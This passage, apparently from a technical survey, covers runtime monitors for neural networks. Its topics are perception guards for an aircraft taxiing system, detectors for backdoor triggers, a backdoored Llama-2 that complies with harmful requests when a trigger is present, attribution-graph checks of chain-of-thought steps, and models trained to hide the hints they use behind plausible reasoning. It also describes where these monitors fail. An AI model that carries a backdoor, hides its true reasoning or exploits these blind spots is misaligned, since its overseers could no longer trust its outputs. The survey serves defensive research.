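The last row uses one table for all the images, as the original analysis did. This amounts to choosing the light at random at every step, but real light doesn't switch between day and night from one step to the next. The mixed figure is ten times the bright-day figure and only slightly more than half the figure for the dark.

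TaxiNet also makes the same mistake in many dark images. When the aircraft was centred and straight, it got the position right but the heading wrong, as left, in 621 dark images, and got both right in only 499. Another image taken in the same darkness is unlikely to correct this. If the guard rejects most dark images, the system will soon abort at night, and if it accepts them, most of the errors will remain. Păsăreanu and colleagues give a single pass rate for all light conditions, so we can't tell which would happen.

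A simple light sensor might be more useful here than rules about neurons. It would check the operating conditions, like the position check that Dario and colleagues tested on the runway detector.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) present a way to assess how far a safety result still applies in a new environment. They replace each probability in the model with an interval and calculate the worst case within those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance that its true probabilities fall inside the intervals. For example, they might find a 90% chance that the model still applies and that, if it does, at least 95% of runs are safe. They tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill and on a synthetic task, but not on TaxiNet.

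Another approach is to model the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained small image generators for taxiing and emergency braking. The generators' adjustable inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so the researchers can state which conditions a safety proof covers. They ran the proofs only on braking. Such a proof holds for a real system only as far as the generated images resemble what its camera would record.

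### Acting on the alarm

An error of 1 metre is less serious on the centre line than near the edge, but the TaxiNet rules treat both alike. Using another version of TaxiNet, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead trained a detector on simulated images that led the aircraft off the runway. When the detector raises an alarm, a fallback controller takes over. This detector worked better than those based on the size of the estimation error, but it is a neural network and has no readable rules.

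Some of the researchers who worked on the guard later developed a method that restricts what the aircraft may do instead of rejecting images. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) had the network return a set of possible states, large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If no action meets this condition, the aircraft has to stop or call for help.

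In tests on a simulated robot on a taxiway, the shield generally reduced failures compared with a shield that used a single estimate. At 95%, the robot could also complete more runs, but at 99% or above the sets were so large that it often got stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use the history of estimates and actions to narrow down where the aircraft could be. They point out that a new controller changes which positions the aircraft visits but not how often the network misreads each one, so a table of error rates for each position remains valid. A change in lighting, however, alters the error rates themselves. Their shield uses intervals to allow for some uncertainty in these rates, but its guarantee holds only if the true rates stay within those intervals.

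Each shield was tested in 200 simulated TaxiNet runs of up to 20 steps, with the settings chosen to minimise failures. Of the shields that used the run's history, the most cautious failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, so 53% finished safely. A shield that used only the latest estimate failed in 8.5% of runs but got stuck in all the others. Both shields use only the network's estimates, so neither can detect when the network reaches a correct estimate in an unusual way.

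## Rules that detect inputs carrying a backdoor trigger

A backdoor gives researchers inputs for which they already know how the network reaches its answer. To plant one, someone usually adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class, such as "7", so the network learns to classify any image with the patch as "7".

The extra route that a backdoor creates should be visible in the neurons. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) explains that clean and poisoned inputs can lead to similar predictions through different neurons, and that the difference is clearest in the last hidden layer.

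However, the patch also makes the image unfamiliar and the answer wrong, so a monitor could pass this test by detecting either of those instead of the route. A useful control would be to show the same patched images to a network without a backdoor. The patch would be just as unfamiliar, but the network would have no special route for it, so a monitor that detects the route shouldn't raise an alarm.

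### How AntidoteRT learns the signature of a trigger

In *AntidoteRT* (2022), Muhammad Usman and colleagues used Prophecy's rules to detect triggers while a network is in use. Their tool works as follows:

1. It runs the network on clean images and on some images that carry the trigger. The engineers must know the true label of each.
2. Prophecy learns a decision tree from the activations in the last dense layer, a late layer in which each neuron is connected to every neuron in the layer before. All misclassified images share one label.
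3. AntidoteRT takes the error rules with the most support and treats them as the signature of the trigger.
4. It checks each new image against those rules and raises an alarm if one matches.

The third step relies on a difference between ordinary and planted errors. A network may misread one 4 because it is slanted and another because it is smudged, so a rule for ordinary errors tends to have little support. The network misreads all the patched images for the same reason, so one rule can cover many of them.

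After an alarm, the tool can also try to repair the answer. The published version, *Rule-Based Runtime Mitigation Against Poison Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), describes two ways to do this. One uses the rules for correct answers to estimate what the label should have been. The other locates the trigger in the image and paints over it in a neutral colour.

### Detection rates

Usman and colleagues tested the tool on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They varied the share of the available poisoned images used to train the tree.

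| Dataset | Triggered images caught, learning from 25% | Triggered images caught, learning from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 76% |
| GTSRB | 95% | 92% |

The tool wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean images. It also caught 88% of images with a DFST trigger, which is harder to describe than a fixed patch because it varies from image to image.

These are the best results so far for rules over neurons. At a similar false-positive rate, SelfChecker caught about 61% of ordinary errors, though on different networks. Planted errors are probably easier to catch because they share a cause. Prophecy's trial on CLIP also suggests this, since its error rule came from 48 unrelated errors and did no better than chance, while rules from 50 poisoned digits caught about half of the triggered ones. The digit network's last layers are also far smaller than the CLIP layer, so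 a rule is less likely to fit the errors by coincidence.

Most alarms could still be false if few images carry the trigger, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to use it rarely.

Usman and colleagues compared the tool with two detectors that don't need poisoned examples. STRIP overlays other images on the new one and checks whether the network's prediction changes. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same prediction, so one that never changes is suspicious. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that would turn images of any class into one target class, and treats an unusually small patch as a likely trigger.

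The published abstract reports that AntidoteRT outperforms STRIP, but the detection rates in the preprint are less favourable. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 89.10% of triggered images, while AntidoteRT caught 83.14% after learning from a quarter of the poisoned images. On MNIST, AntidoteRT was well ahead when it learned from a quarter of the poisoned images, but when it learned from 1% the two were nearly equal, with AntidoteRT at 54.24% and STRIP at 54.31%.

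### Are a few examples enough?

Like any rule learned from failures, AntidoteRT's signature of a trigger needs examples, and an attacker doesn't hand them over. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models: a reasonable collection of ordinary prompts will almost never contain the trigger, which is what makes a backdoor useful in the first place. (That paper's own method compares the suspect model with a presumably clean one and doesn't use rules.)

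Usman and colleagues reply that very few poisoned examples suffice. This holds up well for traffic signs, where the detection rate falls by only three percentage points when the tool learns from 1% of the examples instead of 25%. It doesn't hold for digits, where the same reduction, from 1,250 poisoned images to 50, raises the share of triggered images that the tool misses from 14% to 46%.

Even 50 examples is a lot to require. Someone who has 50 misread digits with the same patch in the corner can see the patch and write a filter for it. The rules would be more useful for a trigger that people can't easily see or describe, so the DFST result is more relevant to practice than the results on fixed patches.

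In the published version, the poisoned samples are "optional". Without them, any error rules must come from the network's ordinary mistakes, and there is no reason to expect these to resemble the trigger's route. The alternative is to use only the rules for correct answers and treat any input that satisfies none of them as suspicious, much as with the stored patterns. *Prophecy*, which appeared three years later, still describes AntidoteRT as a tool that learns from both clean and poisoned samples.

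Stored patterns don't fully avoid the problem either, because the attacker has changed the labels of the poisoned training images. If a patched 4 is labelled "7" and the network outputs "7", the image counts as correctly classified. Its pattern would then go into the stored set for 7, and the monitor would accept the trigger as normal. The defence therefore needs a reference set that the attacker hasn't touched. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), many defences that inspect activations need some labelled or trusted data for calibration.

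Another way to get examples is to search the network for triggers. Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) turned this search into a verification problem in *VPN*. A solver tries to prove that no trigger exists. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a candidate trigger, which they test on images. Triggers found in a small network also worked on a larger, better-trained one. Engineers could add such a trigger to clean images and learn rules from the resulting errors.

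The search for a trigger can't be fast in every case, because it must find one patch that works on all images. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than those in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. Here, even checking a proposed patch means ruling out every image on which it might fail. Some real triggers may still be easy to find, since the result concerns only the worst case.

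### Right answers that use the trigger

A rule learned from errors can miss a departure that leads to the right answer, even when the training data includes triggered inputs. Suppose an attacker adds a neuron T to the pump's network. T turns on when somebody enters a secret code and keeps the pump running whatever the sensors show. Nobody presses the stop button, so neuron B stays off and the table leaves B out.

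| Pressure and temperature both high | Code entered | Neuron A | Neuron T | Network | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | off | off | run | run |
| yes | no | on | off | stop | stop |
| no | yes | off | on | run | run |
| yes | yes | on | on | run | stop |

The only error is in the last row, so a decision tree trained on all four rows gives the rule IF A is on AND T is on THEN raise an alarm. The rule doesn't match the third row, where T is on but the pump should run anyway. That row also departs from normal operation, since T was never on then.

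The image equivalent is a patched picture of a real 7. The network correctly outputs "7", so AntidoteRT doesn't label the picture as a failure. Its rules might still match the picture if the patch affects the same neurons, but nothing in the training ensures this. These pictures would hardly affect the detection rate in a ten-digit task, but they would be the best test of whether a monitor can detect a right answer reached in the wrong way.

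### Grouping inputs by how the network uses them

Some recent methods look for the trigger without labelled failures. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, planted backdoors in a small network that classifies records of computer traffic as benign or malicious. It has 121 input features and three hidden layers of ReLU neurons. As in Aytekin's exact trees, once an input has determined which neurons are on, the rest of the network reduces to a linear formula. The contribution of feature j to the output for input i is

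φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the feature's value and βᵢⱼ is its slope in that formula. Høyheim and colleagues calculated these contributions for all the traffic that the network called benign and sorted the records into clusters with similar contributions. They treated the largest cluster as normal and looked for the features whose average contribution differed most in the others.

The first trigger set one feature, the highest "time to live" of the packets in a record, to 66. In the original data, that feature ranged from 62 to 64. The second trigger also set the lowest time to live to 61. Each trigger was in 1% of the data. In both experiments, the method produced two main clusters.

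| Trigger | Triggered records in the smaller cluster | Triggered records in the larger cluster | Clean records in the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 3,233 | 3 | 0 |
| Two features | 3,143 | 430 | 0 |

The smaller cluster contained 99.9% of the triggered records in the first experiment and 88% in the second, with no false alarms. Comparing contributions also pointed to the right features, which gives an analyst something as readable as the rule "IF the highest time to live is 66 THEN raise an alarm."

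Høyheim and colleagues also put the trigger in some harmless traffic, which the network would have called benign anyway. Only three triggered records fell in the larger cluster in the first experiment, so the method must have caught nearly all of these correctly classified records too. This comes closer to detecting a departure than AntidoteRT's error labels do. But a feature's contribution depends partly on its value, and the trigger's time to live of 66 never occurred in ordinary traffic. Checking that the time to live was between 62 and 64 would have caught every triggered record without examining the network.

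The method needs data that contains the trigger, though the data can be unlabelled. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so a domain expert has to judge whether a suspicious feature makes sense. The evidence comes from one dataset, with backdoors that the researchers planted.

After finding the trigger, they removed it by setting some of the weights from the suspicious features to zero. This raised the network's accuracy on malicious traffic carrying the one-feature trigger from 5% to 91%, the same as on malicious traffic without the trigger. A runtime alarm alone leaves the backdoor in place. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends using such alarms alongside other defences, and warns that triggers made of several parts can evade some of them.

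*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a simpler detector, which applies a handwritten rule to the training data of medical imaging networks. For each class, the method divides the activations into two clusters and scores each image by how far it lies along the direction in which the activations vary most. It flags images that are in the smaller cluster and have scores in the top tenth of their class. The smaller cluster counts only if it holds at most 35% of the class, because the clustering algorithm always returns two groups, even when the class contains no poisoned images. The rule is easy to read, but it describes what its designers expect poisoned images to look like rather than how a particular network works.

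### Detecting an unknown trigger in a decision tree

In one setting, a monitor can catch a trigger without any examples. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this setting as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a model. A trigger is then picked at random from the inputs. The attacker must change the model's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a tiny fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which.

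If the model is a decision tree of moderate size and its inputs are random bits, the defender only has to count the questions on the input's path. A random input reaches a given leaf behind d questions with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender raises an alarm at 20 questions or more. The leaves at least that deep together receive at most a fraction 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰ of random inputs, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.1%.

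Now suppose ε is one in a trillion. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth d₁ in the original tree and at depth d₂ in the altered tree. All inputs that reach both leaves get a changed answer, and they make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵈ¹⁺ᵈ²⁾ of the total. This share can't exceed ε, so d₁ + d₂ must be at least 40. Because the trigger was chosen at random, d₁ is almost certainly below 20, so d₂ must be above 20 and the alarm goes off.

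This is the same idea as an alarm on rarely used branches, but with a proof that it works when the model itself is a tree. The proof doesn't cover a surrogate tree that imitates a network's usual answers, because such a tree may have no branch for the trigger.

In other kinds of model, rare behaviour needn't involve any rare step. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which the original formula's output is on when its last two inputs are both on. The backdoored version gives a different answer on only one input, but its conditions are nested so that each possible combination of values entering an "and" or "or" occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. A monitor that checks these steps one at a time would find nothing unusual. Checking them all jointly wouldn't help, because the joint pattern includes the whole input, which makes every input's pattern equally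 rare. Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor as a single condition that is almost never true, but a monitor would need a method for rewriting it.

"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that its backdoor is unrecognisable. The paper considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this construction.

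### Triggers in language models

AntidoteRT's design might not carry over directly to language models, because their late layers can make a triggered input look normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined a backdoored version of Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In the first layer, harmful prompts had similar activations with and without the trigger. In later layers, the activations for triggered prompts moved away from those for other harmful prompts and came to resemble those for harmless ones.

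A monitor that stores normal patterns from a late layer could accept inputs that carry a trigger. Comparing layers, as SelfChecker does for images, might work better, because a prompt that looks harmful in an early layer and harmless in a later one is unusual even if neither layer's pattern is unusual on its own.

The same study found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate the backdoor. A filter for the original word would miss these. A rule over the model's activations might catch them if they activate the backdoor through the same internal route as the original trigger. A monitor built from only one trigger could then detect new ones, though it would still need examples of inputs that activate the backdoor.

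## Graphs of a language model's computation as a check on its reasoning steps

Language models often write out their working before they answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning, so a monitor can check each step. For example, when Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 when it should have added 7 to 14 first.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such steps from the model's internal computation instead of the text. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), draws a graph of the computation at each step and classifies the step from the graph's statistics.

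### Features and attribution graphs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a rule about a single neuron may be hard to interpret.

A transcoder is a wider network that learns to imitate one of these blocks. For an input x, it computes

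f = TopK(W x), y ≈ V f

y is the block's output, W and V are learned weights, and f is a list of new units called features. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, x has 4,096 numbers and f has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are on at once. Because so few are on, each can represent something narrow, such as multiplication. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested the idea on smaller language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters compared with Llama's 8 billion.

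A transcoder is a surrogate for one block of the network. With one in every layer, the result is a "replacement model", and an attribution graph shows how it processed a particular input. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the strength of the edge from a feature s to a feature t as

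A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the weight connecting the two. Suppose a feature for "multiply next" gets input from two others. One detects a multiplication sign, with activation 2 and weight 1.5, and contributes 3. The other detects an open bracket, with activation 1 and weight −0.5, and contributes −0.5. The total is 2.5, and the feature turns on if this is above its threshold.

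The contributions add up this way only because the method fixes the attention patterns at their values on that input. The graph also has "error nodes", which represent the part of a block's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

### The four stages of CRV

CRV works as follows:

1. It replaces the block of neurons in every layer with a transcoder.
2. At the last token of each reasoning step, it traces influence backwards from the likely next tokens to build an attribution graph.
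3. It prunes the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarises the result as a fixed list of numbers. Some are overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in the next token. Others describe the nodes, such as their average activation and how many are in each layer. The rest describe the shape of the graph, such as how densely connected it is and how short the path is from input to output.
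4. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

Removing the numbers about the graph's shape lowered CRV's AUROC on arithmetic problems the least, from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the overall figures lowered it to 0.896, and removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. Most of the signal therefore doesn't come from which feature influenced which, although those influences make the graph a description of the route the computation took.

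The graph is readable, but the classifier's verdict is harder to interpret because it depends on averages and counts rather than on what the features mean. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a later system could apply rules to those meanings instead.

### Which steps count as wrong

Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to generate solutions to Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions, and the school-level word problems in GSM8K. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the first two tasks, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the judge and the program agreed. They also discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because it's unclear whether a valid calculation on a wrong number counts as correct.

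The agreement rule excludes some especially relevant cases, in which a model simplifies a Boolean expression wrongly but gets the right truth value by luck. The program would accept such a step and a careful judge would reject it, so the step would be left out of the data. The experiment therefore tests how well CRV detects wrong steps, but gives little evidence about whether it detects right results reached in a wrong way.

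The rule also makes errors look rarer than they were. There were 10,000 Boolean expressions at each of the three higher difficulty levels, and the reported accuracy implies that Llama gave about 3,900 wrong final answers on them. But only about 250 of the 126,624 Boolean steps in the data (0.2%) are labelled wrong.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

CRV had a higher AUROC than every baseline on all three tasks. The last column below is the false-positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong steps.

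| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | Correct steps flagged by CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 79.6% |

At that threshold, nearly all of the alarms are false. For 100,000 steps of each kind, the figures give:

| Task | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
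|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 190 | about 79,000 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1,140 | about 36,600 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 6,270 | about 74,400 | 7.8% |

A step flagged by a Boolean alarm is hardly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random, partly because the filtering removed so many errors. If all 3,900 errors had stayed in, about 3% of steps would have been wrong, but even then, at the same detection rates, less than 4% of the alarms would have been correct. The Boolean results are also imprecise, because the test set, a fifth of the data, contained only about 50 wrong steps.

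Catching 95% of errors is demanding, and CRV looks more useful at stricter thresholds, at least for arithmetic. Averaged over all levels of recall, about 29% of its arithmetic alarms are correct, versus less than 6% for the best baseline. A random forest, another classifier made of decision trees, reached 44% using the same graph statistics. For GSM8K the average is only 14%, or 19% with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

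The baselines may also have been easy to beat. The best ones use only the model's scores for possible next tokens and, unlike CRV, don't learn from labelled errors. Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations, but these scored between 0.53 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. For two of the three tasks, the simpler probe did best on the layer that represents the input tokens before any real computation. The probes used activations averaged over the whole step, and a better-designed probe might narrow CRV's lead.

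CRV can sometimes flag a wrong step before the model writes it. When Zhao and colleagues drew the graph at the last token before a step began, the AUROC on arithmetic was 0.860, lower than with the graph drawn after the step but higher than the best baseline.

A monitor that learned only from correct steps would probably have done worse. When Zhao and colleagues projected the statistics for GSM8K onto two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the larger region that correct steps occupied. In this projection, an alarm for graphs unlike any seen on correct steps would miss most errors. CRV detects errors because it learns from labelled examples of them, so it is closer to the failure rules that Prophecy learns than to a set of stored normal patterns.

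### Errors differ between tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others to see whether reasoning errors have something in common. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
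| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

CRV did worse than the best baseline in five of the six transfers. Two of the scores are below 0.5, so the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Training on arithmetic expressions hardly helped with GSM8K problems, even though those problems consist largely of arithmetic.

A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as one trained only on the task being tested, except on Boolean problems. One classifier can therefore cover several tasks if it has labelled errors from each. This requirement is a serious restriction for a general-purpose model, which people use for far more tasks than anyone could label. On a new kind of task, the monitor may keep producing confident but meaningless scores.

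*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared attribution graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each dataset, which a model gave with the help of retrieved documents. The graphs for right answers were deep and densely connected, while those for wrong answers were shallow and depended on a few central nodes. This pattern held across datasets, so errors within one type of task may have more in common than errors across the three tasks that Zhao and colleagues studied. *CodeCircuit* (2026) computes much the same statistics as CRV for each line of code that a model writes.

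### Correcting a step

A graph can show where to intervene as well as whether to flag a step. CRV flagged the step 7 × 14 = 98, partly because of an unusually strong activation in a late layer. Zhao and colleagues traced the activation to a single feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again from that point, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

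They also corrected an error by amplifying a multiplication feature. Given −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model had reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. With the feature amplified, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead and got −41.

Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the patterns CRV detects help cause the errors, but two hand-picked examples are weak evidence. Suppressing a multiplication feature would probably make the model less likely to multiply whatever had caused the mistake, so the first repair doesn't prove that the feature caused it. It would help to know how often such repairs succeed, and how often the same change spoils a correct step.

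Still, few of the monitors described so far give an engineer who receives an alarm a testable hypothesis, such as "the multiplication feature is on too early," rather than a pattern over 40 unnamed neurons.

### Cost

Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument that takes too much computing for routine use. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 high-end processors. CRV must then build a graph for every reasoning step, which takes orders of magnitude more computing than methods that use only the activations or the output. They tested CRV on a single small model and don't know whether the same patterns would appear in larger ones.

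A check that takes a lot of compute could still be worthwhile if a monitor that takes little compute first selected a few suspicious steps. But CRV would then have to separate real errors from correct steps that the first monitor had flagged by mistake, which may be harder than the task Zhao and colleagues tested.

### The graph describes the replacement model

An attribution graph shows how the replacement model reached its output, and the original model may have reached its own differently. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the two models agreed on the most likely next token about 50% of the time, using their largest set of transcoders on a small 18-layer model. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with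 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and prompts.

Researchers can make the outputs match exactly by measuring each transcoder's error on a given input and adding it back in. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the result behaves identically to the original model, "but only on the given input", because the corrections are specific to that input. An exact match obtained this way is not evidence that the two models work alike.

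The error nodes show how much of the computation is unexplained. In one comparison from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to all later layers, and 37% with per-layer transcoders, the kind that CRV uses. The rest came from error nodes, which have no readable meaning.

Unusual inputs can make this worse. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. A readable graph would be most important for safety monitoring in cases like this. But a sudden increase in error nodes might itself be a useful warning, and CRV's statistics include the influence of error nodes.

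Graphs built with fixed attention patterns also leave out why the model attended to one part of the text over another. When asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph showed that the answer came from the letter B in the question, but not why the model attended to that letter. Similarly, if a model copies the wrong number from a word problem, the graph might show the number's influence but not why the model chose it.

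### When a transcoder invents or skips a step

The two "exclusive or" networks described earlier gave the same outputs by different routes, and a transcoder can differ from the block it imitates in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example. The network computes the absolute value of each input using two ReLU neurons, which turn negative numbers into zero:

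|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same two pieces. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a separate feature for that input, although the original network didn't treat it specially. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features, and the separate feature let it represent the input with one feature instead of three. A monitor that relied on this transcoder would report a special route that the network doesn't have. Olah largely fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input the way the network does, but presents this as a preliminary result.

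Transcoders can also leave out a real step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small network that computed a logical formula in two stages. The cross-layer transcoder gave the right outputs but computed them directly from the inputs, skipping the intermediate stage, so it would hide a departure at that stage. CRV's per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut, because each has to reproduce its own layer.

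More recent results cast doubt on many individual features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, roughly 16,500 of about 128,000 features had a close match in the second run, and these accounted for 22% of all feature activations. Most of the matched features were close copies of single neurons in the original model.

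They also compared how the transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in their inputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that copy neurons scored the same on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. A monitor might do as well by reading the strongest neurons directly, without a transcoder, though Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders are better at representing some narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases.

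The evidence that transcoders capture part of the model's actual computation is stronger for arithmetic, where CRV did best. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Unfaithful graphs don't change CRV's measured detection rates, since a classifier can still find errors using their statistics. A graph's totals and averages may also be more stable than its individual features. When Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat data, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 on every task. Faithfulness matters more when somebody uses the graph to explain an alarm, or treats an unusual graph as proof that the original model's computation was unusual.

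### Graphs of the written reasoning

Another kind of graph uses only the text of the reasoning and takes much less computation to build. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, split a model's reasoning into steps at words such as "therefore" and "however". For each pair of steps, a language model judged whether the later one depended on the earlier one, and how. A neural network then used the graph, but none of the text, to predict whether the final answer was right.

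On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its predictions were correct for 64.8% to 70.5% of solutions, depending on which of three models wrote them. A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning was correct for 57.6% to 65.9%, so the structure of the text adds a little information beyond length. The network relied mostly on early planning steps in solutions with right answers, but gave more weight to middle steps that combined many earlier lines of reasoning in solutions with wrong answers.

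These graphs were almost no help in finding a false statement or a miscalculation within a step. The network identified only 7.9% of the steps with such errors, and 7.0% of those that were partly wrong. This makes sense, because "5 + 9 = 15" can have the same connections to other steps as "5 + 9 = 14". CRV did best on errors in arithmetic expressions, so the two methods may complement each other. No experiment described here tested them on the same problems.

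Banfi and colleagues also used the graphs to choose among a model's answers. The model answered each of 600 questions five times, and using the graphs to pick the most promising answer raised accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%, or to 56.1% in combination with a measure of the model's uncertainty. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 68.3%. This use avoids the problem of rare errors because the method only has to rank the five answers and doesn't need a threshold for raising an alarm.

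Other text-based methods check the logic more directly. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) connects a step to earlier ones only if the step can be derived from them and the original problem. *LCoT-GV* (2026) finds the connections using models trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, instead of a general language model.

All of these text-based graphs can look normal when the written reasoning isn't how the model reached its answer. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to use hints about the answer hidden in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The trained model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without. They looked for the hidden change by using transcoders trained on the original Gemma as anomaly detectors on the altered one. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought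 via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds attribution graphs of the model's computation for selected sentences of the reasoning, to detect when the text and the computation disagree.

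## Logical rules over a language model's activations

Attribution graphs don't explain why a language model attends to one word rather than another, because they hold the attention patterns fixed. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this limitation by extracting rules from the attention layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. For every token, a head controls how much information comes in from each earlier token.

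### Three kinds of attention rule

The method begins by splitting each head's output into features with a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that reproduces a set of activations using only a few features at a time. At the current token, the activation of a feature u is

activation of u = ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢ · vᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of attention that the current token gives to token i, and vᵢ is a "value score", which is positive if token i promotes the feature and negative if it suppresses it. The shares add up to 1. Both quantities depend on the model's weights, so Friedman and colleagues can work out which pairs of tokens should turn a feature on. They describe three kinds of rule:

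- A skip-gram rule turns a feature on when one token follows another, with any text in between. Their example is "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English". In GPT-2's first layer, one feature comes on at "then" if "If" appeared earlier.
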